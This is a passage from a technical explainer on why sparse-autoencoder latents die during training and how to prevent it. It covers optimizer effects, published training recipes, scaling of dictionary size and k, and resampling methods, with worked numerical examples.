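Each step then moves the weight by $-\eta\, m / \sqrt{s}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. (Adam also corrects both averages early in training and adds a tiny constant to the denominator, but neither matters here.) When a latent stops firing, $g$ becomes zero but $m$ does not, so the weight keeps moving in a direction based on old inputs.

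*Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) describes this problem with a neuron that is active for three batches, silent for ten, and then active again. The numbers below are for one encoder weight during that sequence, assuming the latent had been silent long enough beforehand for both averages to be zero. A gradient of 1 means the weight should decrease.

| Step | Gradient | $m$ | $\sqrt{s}$ | Decrease in the weight, in learning rates |
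|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, firing | 1 | 0.100 | 0.032 | 3.2 |
| 3, firing | 1 | 0.271 | 0.055 | 5.0 |
| 4, silent | 0 | 0.244 | 0.055 | 4.5 |
| 13, silent | 0 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 1.7 |
| 14, firing | −1 | −0.015 | 0.063 | −0.2 |

The weight decreases by 12 learning rates during the three active steps and by another 29 during the ten silent steps. Plain gradient descent would have moved it by 3 learning rates and stopped. If the gradient was lowering the latent's activation, momentum keeps lowering it after the latent stops firing, when no new gradient can oppose the movement. At step 14 the gradient reverses, but the old momentum cancels 85% of it.

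When a latent fires after a long gap, $s$ is close to zero, so the first step is also larger than normal, at 3.2 learning rates compared with about 1 for a weight whose gradient is steady. For very rare latents, this matters more than leftover momentum from the previous firing. With batches of 4,096 tokens, a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens fires about every 2,400 steps. By then $m$ has vanished and $\sqrt{s}$ has fallen to about 30% of its earlier value. If $s$ has vanished too, a single firing moves each weight by about 32 learning rates in total, and about 90% of that movement happens after the latent has stopped firing.

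Raising the momentum setting so that $m$ survives from one firing to the next would not help. It makes rarely updated weights drift further along old gradients, according to the mathematical analysis in *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (2026).

*Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* reports experiments on image classifiers, not SAEs. In a classifier with a top-$k$ layer, trained on CIFAR-10 pixels, Adam and RMSProp kept killing neurons at every learning rate tried, even after the top-$k$ rule was fully in force. In an ordinary ReLU classifier, the same two optimisers killed up to 95% of neurons with little effect on accuracy, while gradient descent, with or without momentum, killed none.

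RMSProp has no momentum term, and the recorded updates show that it did not move dead neurons, yet it killed neurons much as Adam did. Both optimizers divide by $\sqrt{s}$, so the oversized steps after a silence are probably at least as harmful as the drift. The largest updates in the experiments tended to occur when a neuron fired again after being silent for some time. The effect also depends on the data. Neither optimizer left dead neurons when the classifier was trained on features from another network instead of pixels.

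### SparseAdam

SparseAdam is a version of Adam that updates a weight and its two averages only when the weight gets a nonzero gradient. In the example, it would leave the weight unchanged for all ten silent steps. It also keeps $s$ from decaying, which prevents the oversized step when the latent fires again. But it still stores the old momentum, so at step 14 it would move the weight by 2.3 learning rates in the old direction, despite the reversed gradient. That is far less than the 29 learning rates of drift under Adam.

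The evidence in SAEs comes from the largest runs by Wang and colleagues, where adding SparseAdam to Active Subspace Initialization brought the share of dead latents below 1%. The combination also gave the lowest reconstruction error at large dictionary sizes.

Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser, from 0.00001 to 0.0004, and settled on 0.00004 for Adam and 0.00006 for SparseAdam, so a badly chosen rate for Adam is unlikely to explain the result. Each SAE trained on 800 million tokens in batches of 4,096. The result covers one layer of one model and does not show how well SparseAdam works with ordinary initialization. We expect SparseAdam to help most with large dictionaries, since their latents fire more rarely on average.

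### Anthropic's April 2024 recipe

Several of these ideas come together in the training procedure that Anthropic published in April 2024. Its loss no longer requires decoder vectors of length 1, and multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of the decoder vector:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert v_i \rVert$$

Anthropic considers this the most important change from its 2023 method. The rest of the procedure, with $d$ as the length of the activation vector, is:

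1. Shuffle the activations and multiply them all by one constant, so that their average length is $\sqrt{d}$.
2. Draw decoder vectors in random directions with a fixed length, usually about 0.1. Copy each to its encoder vector and set all biases to zero.
3. Train with Adam for about 200,000 steps, with batches of 2,048 or 4,096, a learning rate of about 0.00005 and no weight decay. Limit the length of the whole gradient to 1.
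4. Raise $\lambda$ linearly from 0 to its final value, usually 5, over the first 5% of steps.
5. Lower the learning rate linearly to zero over the last 20% of steps.

In a run of 200,000 steps, $\lambda$ reaches its full value of 5 at step 10,000, when the warm-up ends. At step 1,000, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and a latent stays active on an input if it can explain more than 0.25 units of the remaining error along its direction. By the end of the warm-up, that threshold has risen to 2.5 units, which is about 4% of the average activation's length of 64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. The warm-up gives training time to move decoder vectors toward useful directions before the penalty reaches full strength.

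With this recipe, Anthropic kept the share of dead latents under 1% and stopped using resampling and ghost gradients. It trained dictionaries of several million latents without trouble, whereas the 2023 method often produced many dead or nearly identical latents at large sizes. Anthropic did not test every change separately, so we cannot credit the low share to the warm-up alone. The activations probably also had small offsets, as explained earlier.

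### Anthropic's January 2025 recipe

The later recipe from Anthropic uses JumpReLU, with $\exp(t_i)$ as each latent's learned threshold. It also adds a loss for latents that do not fire:

1. Scale and shuffle the activations as before.
2. Draw the entries of the decoder vectors uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{d}$ and $1/\sqrt{d}$. Set each encoder vector to $d/n$ times its decoder vector, where $n$ is the dictionary size.
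3. Start $b$ at zero and each $t_i$ at 0.1. Choose each $c_i$ from data, as described earlier, for a firing frequency of $10{,}000/n$.
4. Train with Adam in batches of 32,768, with a learning rate of about 0.0002 that falls to zero over the last 20% of steps. Limit the length of the gradient to 1.
5. Raise the sparsity coefficient linearly from zero over the whole of training, to a final value of about 20.
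6. Add the pre-activation loss below with a coefficient of $\lambda_P = 3 \times 10^{-6}$.

The sparsity penalty is $\lambda_S \sum_i \tanh(4 z_i \lVert v_i \rVert)$, which levels off as the activation grows. It pushes hard on weak activations and hardly at all on strong ones. The pre-activation loss is

$$L_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\exp(t_i) - f_i(x)\big)\, \lVert v_i \rVert$$

Anthropic defines $f_i(x)$ as the latent's activation, which is zero when the latent is silent. Under that definition, the loss would lower a silent latent's threshold but never change its encoder vector, so a latent whose pre-activation is always negative would stay dead. The loss's name and Anthropic's description of it as a gradient signal for inactive latents suggest that $f_i(x)$ should be the pre-activation $a_i$. The derivative with respect to $a_i$ is then $-\lambda_P \lVert v_i \rVert$ whenever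 the latent is below its threshold, so gradient descent raises the pre-activation until the latent fires.

The coefficient is tiny because this loss acts on nearly every token. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens gets about 100,000 small pushes for each firing, which add up to $0.3 \lVert v_i \rVert$. The size of the coefficient hardly matters for a completely dead latent, because the pre-activation loss is the latent's only source of gradient and Adam turns even a small steady gradient into steps of about the learning rate. At 0.0002 per step, $c_i$ alone would rise by 1 after 5,000 steps.

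Anthropic found this loss extremely helpful in reducing dead latents but did not report what share of latents were dead with this recipe. The April recipe is simpler and has a published figure for that share, so it is easier to check a new setup against.

### Muon, Signum and lowering k gradually

The evidence for other optimisers is informal. One practitioner, commenting on *deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, a LessWrong post about SAEs with extra layers, reports fixing dead latents with the optimisers Muon or Signum, or by lowering $k$ linearly during training. These optimisers also seemed to cut training time by about half. The comment doesn't include the share of latents that were dead or a controlled comparison. The post's author reports that a small penalty on the standard deviation of the pre-activations also reduced dead latents, with little increase in reconstruction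 error.

Signum moves every weight by the same amount per step, using only the sign of its momentum. Muon rescales the momentum of a weight matrix so that the update is about equally large in all the directions it covers, which could help latents with small gradients. Signum's success is hard to reconcile with stale momentum being the main cause of death, because a silent latent's momentum keeps its sign as it decays, so Signum should keep moving the latent by the full amount at each step for hundreds of steps. Perhaps that movement sometimes makes a silent latent fire again, but nobody in the discussion tested this.

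Lowering $k$ gradually during training has a clearer rationale. With 8,192 latents, starting at $k = 640$ instead of 64 gives ten times as many latents a gradient on each input. Latents that would have been dead from the start because they never ranked in the top 64 can then learn a useful direction before $k$ falls.

The same schedule can kill latents if $k$ falls faster than they learn. Simon and colleagues mention that lowering $k$ can kill latents even when none are dead at the start, but they give no data. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* provides some indirect evidence from image classifiers that began with every neuron active and moved gradually to a top-$k$ rule. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate that was too low, many neurons had not moved close enough to the data by the time the rule took effect, and those neurons died all at once.

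Plotting the share of dead latents against $k$ during training can show whether a $k$ schedule is killing latents. If the share jumps while $k$ is falling, a slower schedule is worth trying before any revival method. Active Subspace Initialization does not work with a $k$ schedule.

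## Choosing dictionary size and sparsity: how the dead share grows

In the largest SAEs of early 2024, the share of dead latents rose steeply with dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and counted the latents that did not activate over 10 million tokens at the end of training.

| Latents | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million |
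| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The number of live latents still grew. The dictionary with 34 million latents was 8 times larger than the one with 4 million and had 4.3 times as many live latents. Over both steps in the table, the live count grew roughly as $n^{0.7}$, so doubling the dictionary gave about 1.6 times as many. Three runs are too few to establish a law, and they may have differed in learning rate and training length.

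Templeton and colleagues used a recipe with which Anthropic had reported fewer than 1% dead latents a month earlier, in April 2024. The recipe alone therefore does not keep latents alive at every dictionary size and on every model.

Anthropic had already reported in January 2024 that very large SAEs could easily have more than 50% of their latents dead, even with resampling. It concluded that a smaller SAE with ghost gradients was often a better use of compute, although ghost gradients roughly doubled the compute required. The two approaches break even when resampling leaves 50% of latents dead. A resampled SAE with 2 million latents then has 1 million alive, about as many as an SAE with 1 million latents and ghost gradients trained with the same compute. Anthropic later changed its view of ghost gradients, but the same arithmetic applies to any method that doubles the compute and keeps nearly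 all latents alive.

Later SAEs had far fewer dead latents at some of these sizes. Wang and colleagues' combination of Active Subspace Initialization and SparseAdam left fewer than 1% of latents dead in an SAE with 1 million latents. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 had 7% dead latents.

### Why larger dictionaries lose more latents

Under TopK, all $n$ latents share $k$ places on each token. Over $T$ training tokens, the average latent therefore fires

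$$\frac{Tk}{n}$$

times. With $k = 64$ and a billion tokens, that is 7.8 million times for a dictionary of 8,192 latents, 61,000 times for one of 1,048,576, and 1,900 times for one of 33.5 million. Latents in a large dictionary therefore get far fewer updates from the same data.

A larger dictionary also has to learn rarer concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*'s synthetic data, the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-0.5}$, so a dictionary that covers four times as many concepts has to include some that are half as common as the rarest in the smaller one. Word frequencies fall more steeply, roughly as $1/i$, and at that rate the rarest concepts would be a quarter as common. Rare latents are also the most exposed to the oversized steps Adam takes after a latent has gone a long time without firing.

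Training budgets usually grow more slowly than dictionaries. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs until the reconstruction error stopped falling, and found that the number of tokens needed grew with dictionary size $n$ roughly as $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. With the GPT-4 exponent, a dictionary 128 times larger gets about 23 times as many tokens, so its average latent fires about 18% as many times over the whole run.

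Gao and colleagues point out that this trend must eventually break, because otherwise the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero. An exponent very slightly below 1 could last, because an extremely wide TopK SAE with their initialization already reconstructs well before training. The exponents also describe when the average error levels off, which can happen while many rare latents are still learning or dead, because rare latents contribute little to that error.

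Templeton and colleagues chose the length of their largest run differently, by predicting which combination of dictionary size and training steps would give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. As compute grew, the best number of latents increased somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so tokens per latent again fell with scale. This may be one reason so many of the 34 million latents were dead.

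Part of the increase could also be counting error, because larger dictionaries probably have more latents that fire too rarely to show up reliably in the 10-million-token window.

### Dictionary size before training

When activations have a constant offset, a larger dictionary also has a larger dead share at the first step. The TopK formula from the section on offsets gives the dead share as $\Phi(t_k - C/\gamma)$, where $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$. The example below uses a moderate offset ratio of $\gamma = 4$, with $k = 64$ and $C = 4.26$, so $C/\gamma$ is 1.065. A latent can fire if its shift is at least $t_k - 1.065$ standard deviations above the average shift.

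| Latents | $t_k$ | Shift needed | Dead | Able to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 2.42 | 1.35 | 91% | about 720 |
| 65,536 | 3.10 | 2.03 | 98% | about 1,400 |
| 1,048,576 | 3.84 | 2.78 | 99.7% | about 2,900 |

Making the dictionary 128 times larger multiplies the number of latents that can fire by only 4, because the threshold for entering the top $k$ rises with dictionary size.

These numbers describe only the start of training on off-center data. In Simon and colleagues' synthetic runs, dead latents recovered at offsets this small. But those SAEs had only 100 latents by default, so the runs do not show how long recovery would take with a million latents.

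Centering removes this effect of size if the activations vary about equally in all directions. Each latent then starts out firing on about $k/n$ of tokens. Even with 1,048,576 latents, that is about 610 times in 10 million tokens. If larger dictionaries have more dead latents on such data, the additional deaths must happen during training.

It therefore makes sense to center the activations before enlarging the dictionary. Simon and colleagues compared the two changes on layer 24 of the protein model ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8. Using SAEs with $k = 16$, they counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one latent that detected them well (F1 above 0.7).

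| Latents | Concepts, $b$ at zero | Concepts, centered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Without centering, quadrupling the dictionary size added 12 concepts. Centering added 39 to the smallest SAE, giving it many more concepts than the largest uncentered SAE with about a quarter of the compute. Centering would help much less on a layer with a small offset.

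### The effect of k

In the initialization formula, $k$ and $n$ appear only as the ratio $k/n$, so cutting $k$ to a quarter raises the dead share as much as quadrupling the dictionary. With 8,192 latents and $\gamma = 4$, the formula gives 79% dead at $k = 256$, 91% at $k = 64$ and 97% at $k = 16$.

Low $k$ also goes with more dead latents after training, even when $b$ starts at the centre. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of about 245,000 medical texts and 1,400 questions. Embeddings are the vectors that a search system compares to match questions with documents. These came from two models, BGE and Google's Gemini embedding model. Bouchacourt and Brison also added a loss that pulls a question's latents towards those of its relevant documents. They counted a latent as dead if it fired on none of the training texts or questions.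 The shares below are averages over three random seeds.

| Embedding model | Latents | $k$ | $k/n$ | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9,216 | 64 | 0.7% | 29% |
| Gemini | 9,216 | 128 | 1.4% | 14% |
| BGE | 3,072 | 64 | 2.1% | 5% |
| Gemini | 9,216 | 256 | 2.8% | 4% |
| BGE | 3,072 | 128 | 4.2% | 1% |
| BGE | 3,072 | 256 | 8.3% | 1% |

Sorting the six settings by $k/n$ also sorts them by dead share, even though they come from two embedding models. But the ratio alone does not determine the dead share. On the residual stream at layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues found only 0.3% of latents dead with $k/n$ at 0.1%. Bouchacourt and Brison also used small batches of 512, a fairly high learning rate of 0.0005, and up to 100 passes over the same texts. Bricken and colleagues suspected that all three kill latents, so $k$ might have had less effect with larger batches, a lower learning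 rate and fewer passes.

Adding the AuxK loss cut the dead share on Gemini embeddings from 29% to 0.4% at $k = 64$, and from 14% to 2% at $k = 128$. Search quality stayed about the same on the medical collection used for training. On five other collections, it was about the same in seven of ten comparisons and worse in three. The revived latents apparently contained little information useful for search.

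Lowering $k$ slowed the revival of dead latents in SAEs trained on a weather model. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GraphCast, a forecasting network that represents the globe as 40,962 points. Each point has an activation vector of length 512, and 40 years of weather at six-hour intervals gave 2.39 billion vectors. They varied $k$ from 16 to 256 and $n$ from 2,048 to 16,384. Every run used an auxiliary loss for latents that had not fired for 5 million vectors.

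Sparser SAEs needed much more data to revive their dead latents, especially when the dictionary was large. For each dictionary size, the amount of data needed to get 90% of latents alive roughly followed a power law in $k$. Some of the sparsest SAEs always had some dead latents. Training the weather SAEs for longer reduced the dead share, whereas Bricken and colleagues associated longer training with more dead latents. This is probably because the auxiliary loss kept reviving latents in the weather SAEs, while an L1 penalty kept pushing them towards zero in Bricken and colleagues' SAEs.

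At low $k$, a larger dictionary also had no measurable effect on the final error. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the dead latents may be responsible. They may be only part of the reason, because Gao and colleagues found a similar interaction in GPT-4 SAEs trained with measures against dead latents. In the formula they fitted to the error, the part that depends on $n$ shrinks as $n^{-0.13}$ at $k = 16$ and as $n^{-0.25}$ at $k = 256$, so doubling the dictionary lowers that part by about 9% at $k = 16$ and 16% at $k = 256$. When only 16 latents can be active per input, extra latents have fewer chances to reduce the error, even if they are alive.

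### Low L0 on synthetic data

*SynthSAEBench* tests SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known concept directions, with an average of 34 concepts active at a time. The SAEs have 4,096 latents and an L0 between 15 and 45, and they train on 200 million samples.

At an L0 of 15, dead latents became more common in BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, both trained with an auxiliary loss. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. The increase was larger in Matryoshka SAEs, which divide the dictionary into nested groups and require each group to reconstruct the input without the latents outside it. Giving each group its own auxiliary loss reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them.

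Many of these latents still fired, but much less than once per window. *SynthSAEBench* attributes this to the SAEs settling into poor solutions. An auxiliary loss may have trouble improving such latents, because a single firing keeps a latent from being counted as dead for a whole window, even if it has learned nothing useful.

Among the other designs, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had no trouble with dead latents as long as the penalty increased gradually at the start. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time by how well each matches the remaining error, never had any. This selection rule probably helps because a latent that points along the unexplained part of the input can fire once the contributions of stronger latents are subtracted. But these SAEs recovered the true concepts poorly despite having the best reconstruction of all the designs, so a dictionary with no dead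 latents can still be bad.

### Does larger always mean more dead?

Comparisons between projects do not support a general rule linking dictionary size to dead share. SAEs with 8,192 latents had very different dead shares on GPT-2 and AlphaFold3. At about 1 million latents, the dead share was 2% on Claude 3 Sonnet and 87% in the standard SAE that Wang and colleagues trained on attention outputs. The GPT-4 SAE with 16 million latents had a fifth of the dead share of the Claude SAE with 4 million. The network, the layer and the training method can each affect the dead share more than dictionary size does.

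The number of tokens per latent does not explain these differences either. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens, or about 2,500 per latent. The largest GraphCast SAEs had up to 146,000 vectors per latent, and some of the sparsest still had dead latents at the end of training. Neighbouring points on the globe have similar weather, so those vectors probably contain much less independent information than their number suggests.

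Within one project, a larger dictionary usually had a larger dead share. This was true of the Claude SAEs, Anthropic's earlier SAEs, and the Qwen3-8B SAEs in *Size Doesn't Matter*. The rule therefore seems reasonable when the layer, recipe, $k$ and number of tokens are fixed. It is a poor guide to whether a particular large SAE will fail, because all of these can change along with the size.

### Budgeting tokens and latents

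A pilot run on the same layer is the best basis for choosing a dictionary size. Suppose a pilot with 32,768 latents, $k = 64$ and 1 billion tokens has few dead latents, and the planned SAE has 1,048,576 latents, 32 times as many. Training compute is roughly proportional to latents times tokens. The table compares three token budgets for the larger SAE, and its last column shows how many times a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear in each.

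| Run | Tokens | Average firings per latent | Compute | Examples of the rare concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1 billion | 2 million | 1 | 100 |
| Same tokens | 1 billion | 61,000 | 32 | 100 |
| Tokens grow as $n^{0.65}$ | 9.5 billion | 580,000 | 304 | 950 |
| Tokens grow as $n$ | 32 billion | 2 million | 1,024 | 3,200 |

The $n^{0.65}$ budget is a sensible minimum for letting the error level off. Increasing the number of tokens in proportion to $n$ keeps the number of updates per latent constant, but requires more than three times as many tokens. The last column matters most if the larger dictionary is meant to find rare concepts. Adding latents does not add examples, and a concept with only 100 examples in the whole run may be too rare to learn.

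Gao and colleagues argue against choosing the size only by the lowest error for a given amount of compute, since SAEs are trained for their latents rather than their reconstructions. Ideally, they would train for longer than that rule suggests but stop before full convergence. The largest Claude SAE illustrates the risk, because the same compute could have trained a dictionary of 12 million latents for about 2.8 times as many steps. It is unknown how many of those latents would have survived, but the longer run would have given them more chances to learn.

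The learning rate should fall as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate at which training still converged was proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a dictionary 32 times larger, this means dividing the rate by about 5.7, which would lower a rate of 0.0001 to 0.000018. Keeping the pilot's rate could kill latents, and their deaths would then be wrongly attributed to the dictionary's size.

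It is better not to raise $k$ just to lower the dead share. On synthetic data, a higher L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their concept but fire more often when it was absent. Gao and colleagues found that a higher L0 also made latents harder to explain with simple text patterns, although it improved some other measures. A pilot at two or three values of $k$ is still useful, because a jump in the dead share at the lowest value may mean that value is too low for the data. An L0 of 15 was probably too low for synthetic inputs with 34 active concepts.

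The number of live latents is more informative than the dead share for comparing dictionary sizes. If doubling the dictionary gives 1.6 times as many live latents, as in the Claude SAEs, the larger SAE may still represent new concepts even though the dead share is rising. If the live count hardly changes and the error stays the same, the extra latents waste compute.

More live latents can also make a concept harder to find. In the GraphCast SAEs, the best single latents for detecting tropical cyclones came from dictionaries of 2,048 and 4,096 latents. MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that larger dictionaries split cyclones into several latents, perhaps one for each region. Someone who wants one latent per broad concept may therefore prefer a smaller dictionary, even when a larger one would have no dead latents.

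## Resampling dead latents

Some latents usually stop firing even with well-prepared activations and careful training settings. The most direct remedy is to overwrite their weights. Resampling does this with a direction taken from inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, so the new latent starts out firing on inputs where it can reduce the error.

### The six steps

Bricken and colleagues published the procedure that later versions adapt. Their SAEs train for 1 million steps, and resampling works as follows:

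1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Calculate the SAE's loss on each of 819,200 randomly chosen inputs.
3. Give each input a probability of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw an input with these probabilities. Scale it to length 1 and make it the latent's decoder vector.
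5. Scale the same input to 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder vectors, and make it the latent's encoder vector. Set the latent's bias $c_i$ to zero.
6. Reset Adam's running averages for every weight and bias that changed.

The checks are 25,000 steps apart, but each covers only the previous 12,500 steps. A resampled latent therefore has 12,500 steps to settle before the period covered by the next check begins. All four checks fall in the first tenth of training, which leaves the resampled latents at least 900,000 steps to learn. However, latents that die after step 100,000 stay dead.

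The sample of 819,200 inputs is as large as 100 training batches of 8,192. A concept that occurs on one token in 100,000 appears about 8 times in the sample but is absent from most single batches. Rare concepts are often the ones the SAE has not learned yet, so a small sample would miss many of the best candidates.

Squaring the loss makes the inputs with the highest loss more likely to be drawn. Suppose there are only four inputs, with losses of 1, 1, 2 and 4. The squares are 1, 1, 4 and 16, which add up to 22, so the probabilities are about 5%, 5%, 18% and 73%. If the probabilities were proportional to the loss itself, the input with the highest loss would have a probability of only 50%.

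Sampling inputs in proportion to their squared loss can select the same outlier many times. If one of the 819,200 inputs has 100 times the loss of each of the others, it is 10,000 times as likely to be drawn and gets about 1.2% of the draws. With 1,000 dead latents, about 12 would receive that input. They would start with identical weights and get identical gradients, so in a ReLU SAE they would remain copies of each other. Drawing without replacement avoids this.

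### A new latent's first activations

Take the input with a loss of 4, and suppose it is $(1.5, 2)$ and the SAE reconstructs it as $(1.5, 0)$. Suppose also that $b$ is zero and that the live encoder vectors have an average length of 1. The input has length 2.5, so the new decoder vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the new encoder vector is $(0.12, 0.16)$. On its own input, the latent's first activation is

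$$0.12 \times 1.5 + 0.16 \times 2 = 0.5$$

The table compares this with a full-length encoder vector, on the same input and on two others that the SAE already reconstructs perfectly. The loss is the squared error without the L1 penalty.

| Input | Loss before | Activation at 0.2 | Loss after | Activation at full length | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2), its own | 4 | 0.5 | 2.65 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
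| (2, 0), partly similar | 0 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| (4, −3), unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full-length vector removes slightly more error on the latent's own input, but does 25 times as much damage on the partly similar one. A trained SAE has many more inputs that it handles well than inputs like $(1.5, 2)$, so the damage would soon outweigh the gain. Bricken and colleagues call the short encoder vector and the zero bias crucial because the new latent should fire only weakly and interfere little with the rest of the SAE. The gradient then strengthens the latent's response to $(1.5, 2)$, where the remaining error still points partly along the decoder vector, and weakens its response to $(2, 0)$.

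The bias has to change because a dead latent often has a strongly negative one. If the new latent in the example kept an old bias of −2, its pre-activation on its own input would be −1.5, and it would be inactive from the start.

A new latent with a zero encoder bias fires on about half of all unrelated inputs, because their cosine similarity with its encoder vector is as likely to be positive as negative. In 512 dimensions, this similarity is typically about 0.04 in magnitude, so these activations are about 4% as large as the latent's activation on an input of the same norm that points along its encoder vector. With 1,000 new latents, L0 would rise by about 500 until training lowered their biases.

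The Adam reset probably matters least in the original procedure. With Adam's usual settings, after a latent has been silent for 12,500 steps, its momentum has vanished and $\sqrt{s}$ has fallen to about 0.2% of its former value, so resetting both to zero changes almost nothing. But after only 1,000 silent steps, $\sqrt{s}$ is still at about 61%. The size of the new latent's first updates would then depend on the gradients of the latent it replaced, so the reset is more useful with shorter windows.

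### Results and side effects

Bricken and colleagues got a lower loss and more interpretable-looking latents with resampling than without it, and resampling also did better than giving dead latents fresh random weights. They suggest that each new set of weights may be another chance to find a promising direction.

They do not say how large the differences were. They also did not ablate the steps, so their results support the procedure as a whole but not the specific choices of 0.2 and of squared loss over plain loss. Resampling became less effective as SAEs grew, and in very large ones more than half of the latents could still be dead.

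Even in their own runs, the loss jumped suddenly after resampling, and training diverged when they resampled too often. They do not explain either problem, but the example suggests how a jump can happen. One new latent lowers the loss on $(1.5, 2)$ from 4 to 2.65. Twelve copies of it, as in the outlier case above, would together add 6 units of the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and raise the loss to 20.8. Latents drawn from different but similar inputs would overshoot in the same way. If the next resampling comes before training has corrected the overshoot, the excess can accumulate.

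### Precedents in dictionary learning

Researchers in signal processing had the same problem long before SAEs existed. Dictionary learning represents each signal as a weighted sum of a few vectors called atoms, which play the role of an SAE's decoder vectors. *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) introduced a widely used algorithm for learning the atoms.

*Proceedings of the third international Traveling Workshop on Interactions between Sparse models* (2016) includes a test of ways to replace unused atoms in K-SVD and other algorithms. Atoms that had stopped being useful never came back into use on their own. Replacing them with random vectors lowered the error in most cases, and replacing them with the worst-represented signal lowered it clearly more. This agrees with what Bricken and colleagues later found for SAEs.

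The best time to replace atoms depended on the size of the dictionary. Small dictionaries, with 128 atoms, did better when the algorithm replaced unused atoms as soon as it found them. Larger ones generally had a lower error when the algorithm updated the whole dictionary before replacing all the unused atoms together. With K-SVD and 512 atoms, waiting gave the lowest error at every iteration.

These experiments support the choice of direction more than the rest of the SAE procedure. K-SVD searches for the best few atoms for each signal instead of using a trained encoder, so it can use a new atom immediately if the atom fits. In an SAE, the new latent also needs an encoder vector that makes it fire on the right inputs without disturbing the others.

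*Dictionary learning* (2018) describes random replacement as the standard treatment for atoms that are never selected, and proposes better candidates. Its algorithm also replaces atoms that are too similar to one another, before replacing unused ones. Resampling in SAEs usually doesn't replace near-copies, because both count as live if they fire, even though one is redundant.

### Variants for TopK SAEs

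Recent versions often point the new latent at the residual error instead of the input. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained TopK SAEs on image and text embeddings. Every 2,500 steps, they replaced each latent that had not fired since the previous check. They drew an input at random, calculated its residual error and scaled the error to length 1. They used the result as the decoder vector and 0.1 times it as the encoder vector, and set the bias to zero. They stopped resampling after 80% of training so the last new latents had time to learn.

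In the two-dimensional example, the residual error is $(0, 2)$, so the new decoder vector would be $(0, 1)$. With an encoder vector 0.2 long, the latent fires at 0.4 and lowers the loss from 4 to 2.56, slightly better than the 2.65 from using the input's direction. It also doesn't fire on $(2, 0)$, so it adds no error there. The residual error leaves out whatever the live latents already reconstruct, so the new latent overlaps less with them.

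Drawing inputs uniformly keeps new latents from concentrating on outliers, but an input with a tiny error is then as likely to be drawn as one with a large error. Scaling the errors to length 1 also removes the difference in their size, so some new latents will point in directions that are mostly noise.

In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) used the residual error at full length. To save memory, these SAEs allow each decoder vector only a few nonzero entries. The same vector also serves as the encoder vector. Every 1,000 steps in runs of 5,000 steps, Mendoza-Smith replaced latents that had fired on fewer than 5 of the last 256,000 inputs. The new direction was the residual error of the input with the largest error in the current batch, restricted to the entries the latent was allowed to use.

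Taken literally, this rule gives every dead latent in a round the same input. The latents in the restricted SAEs still differ because each has its own set of allowed entries, but those in the ordinary baseline SAEs would start as exact copies. The copying may have affected few latents, since 0.6% of the baseline's latents were dead at the end, measured on 5,000 held-out tokens. Under the same resampling rule, a variant that confined all the decoder vectors to two fixed blocks of entries ended with 6.2% dead, compared with 0.7% when the entries varied freely.

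Mendoza-Smith also switched resampling off whenever more than 80% of latents were dead. This was a sensible precaution, since overwriting that much of the dictionary from a single batch would probably cause a severe jump in the loss. But it means that the SAEs with the most dead latents get no resampling. With an offset ratio of only 3, the TopK formula predicts that 84% of latents will be dead at the start of training, so resampling would never begin unless enough of them recovered by themselves.

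*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) uses the shortest resampling interval, for SAEs with 3,072 latents and $k = 16$ trained on a model of patient records. Every 500 steps, the training procedure replaces latents that have not fired for 1,000 steps, using the inputs with the highest loss in the current batch. This takes little extra compute because the SAE has already calculated those losses. However, rare concepts are less likely to be chosen because most of them are missing from any one batch. The short window also gives a rare latent much less time to fire before it is overwritten.

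The researchers did not compare any of these variants with the same SAE without resampling, because they were studying other questions. But Bangachev and colleagues' results show that the same rule can work very differently on different networks. After training, they discarded latents that fired on more than 10% or less than 0.001% of inputs. This left 8,188 of 8,192 latents for the image model BEiT-Base, but only 5,320 for another image model, ViT-MAE-Large.

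### Can a weak latent reach the top k?

A short encoder vector is enough for a resampled latent to activate in a ReLU SAE, but in a TopK SAE the latent's pre-activation must also be among the $k$ largest on some input.

Let $u$ be the new direction, with length 1, and $s$ the length of the new encoder vector. The latent's pre-activation on its own input is

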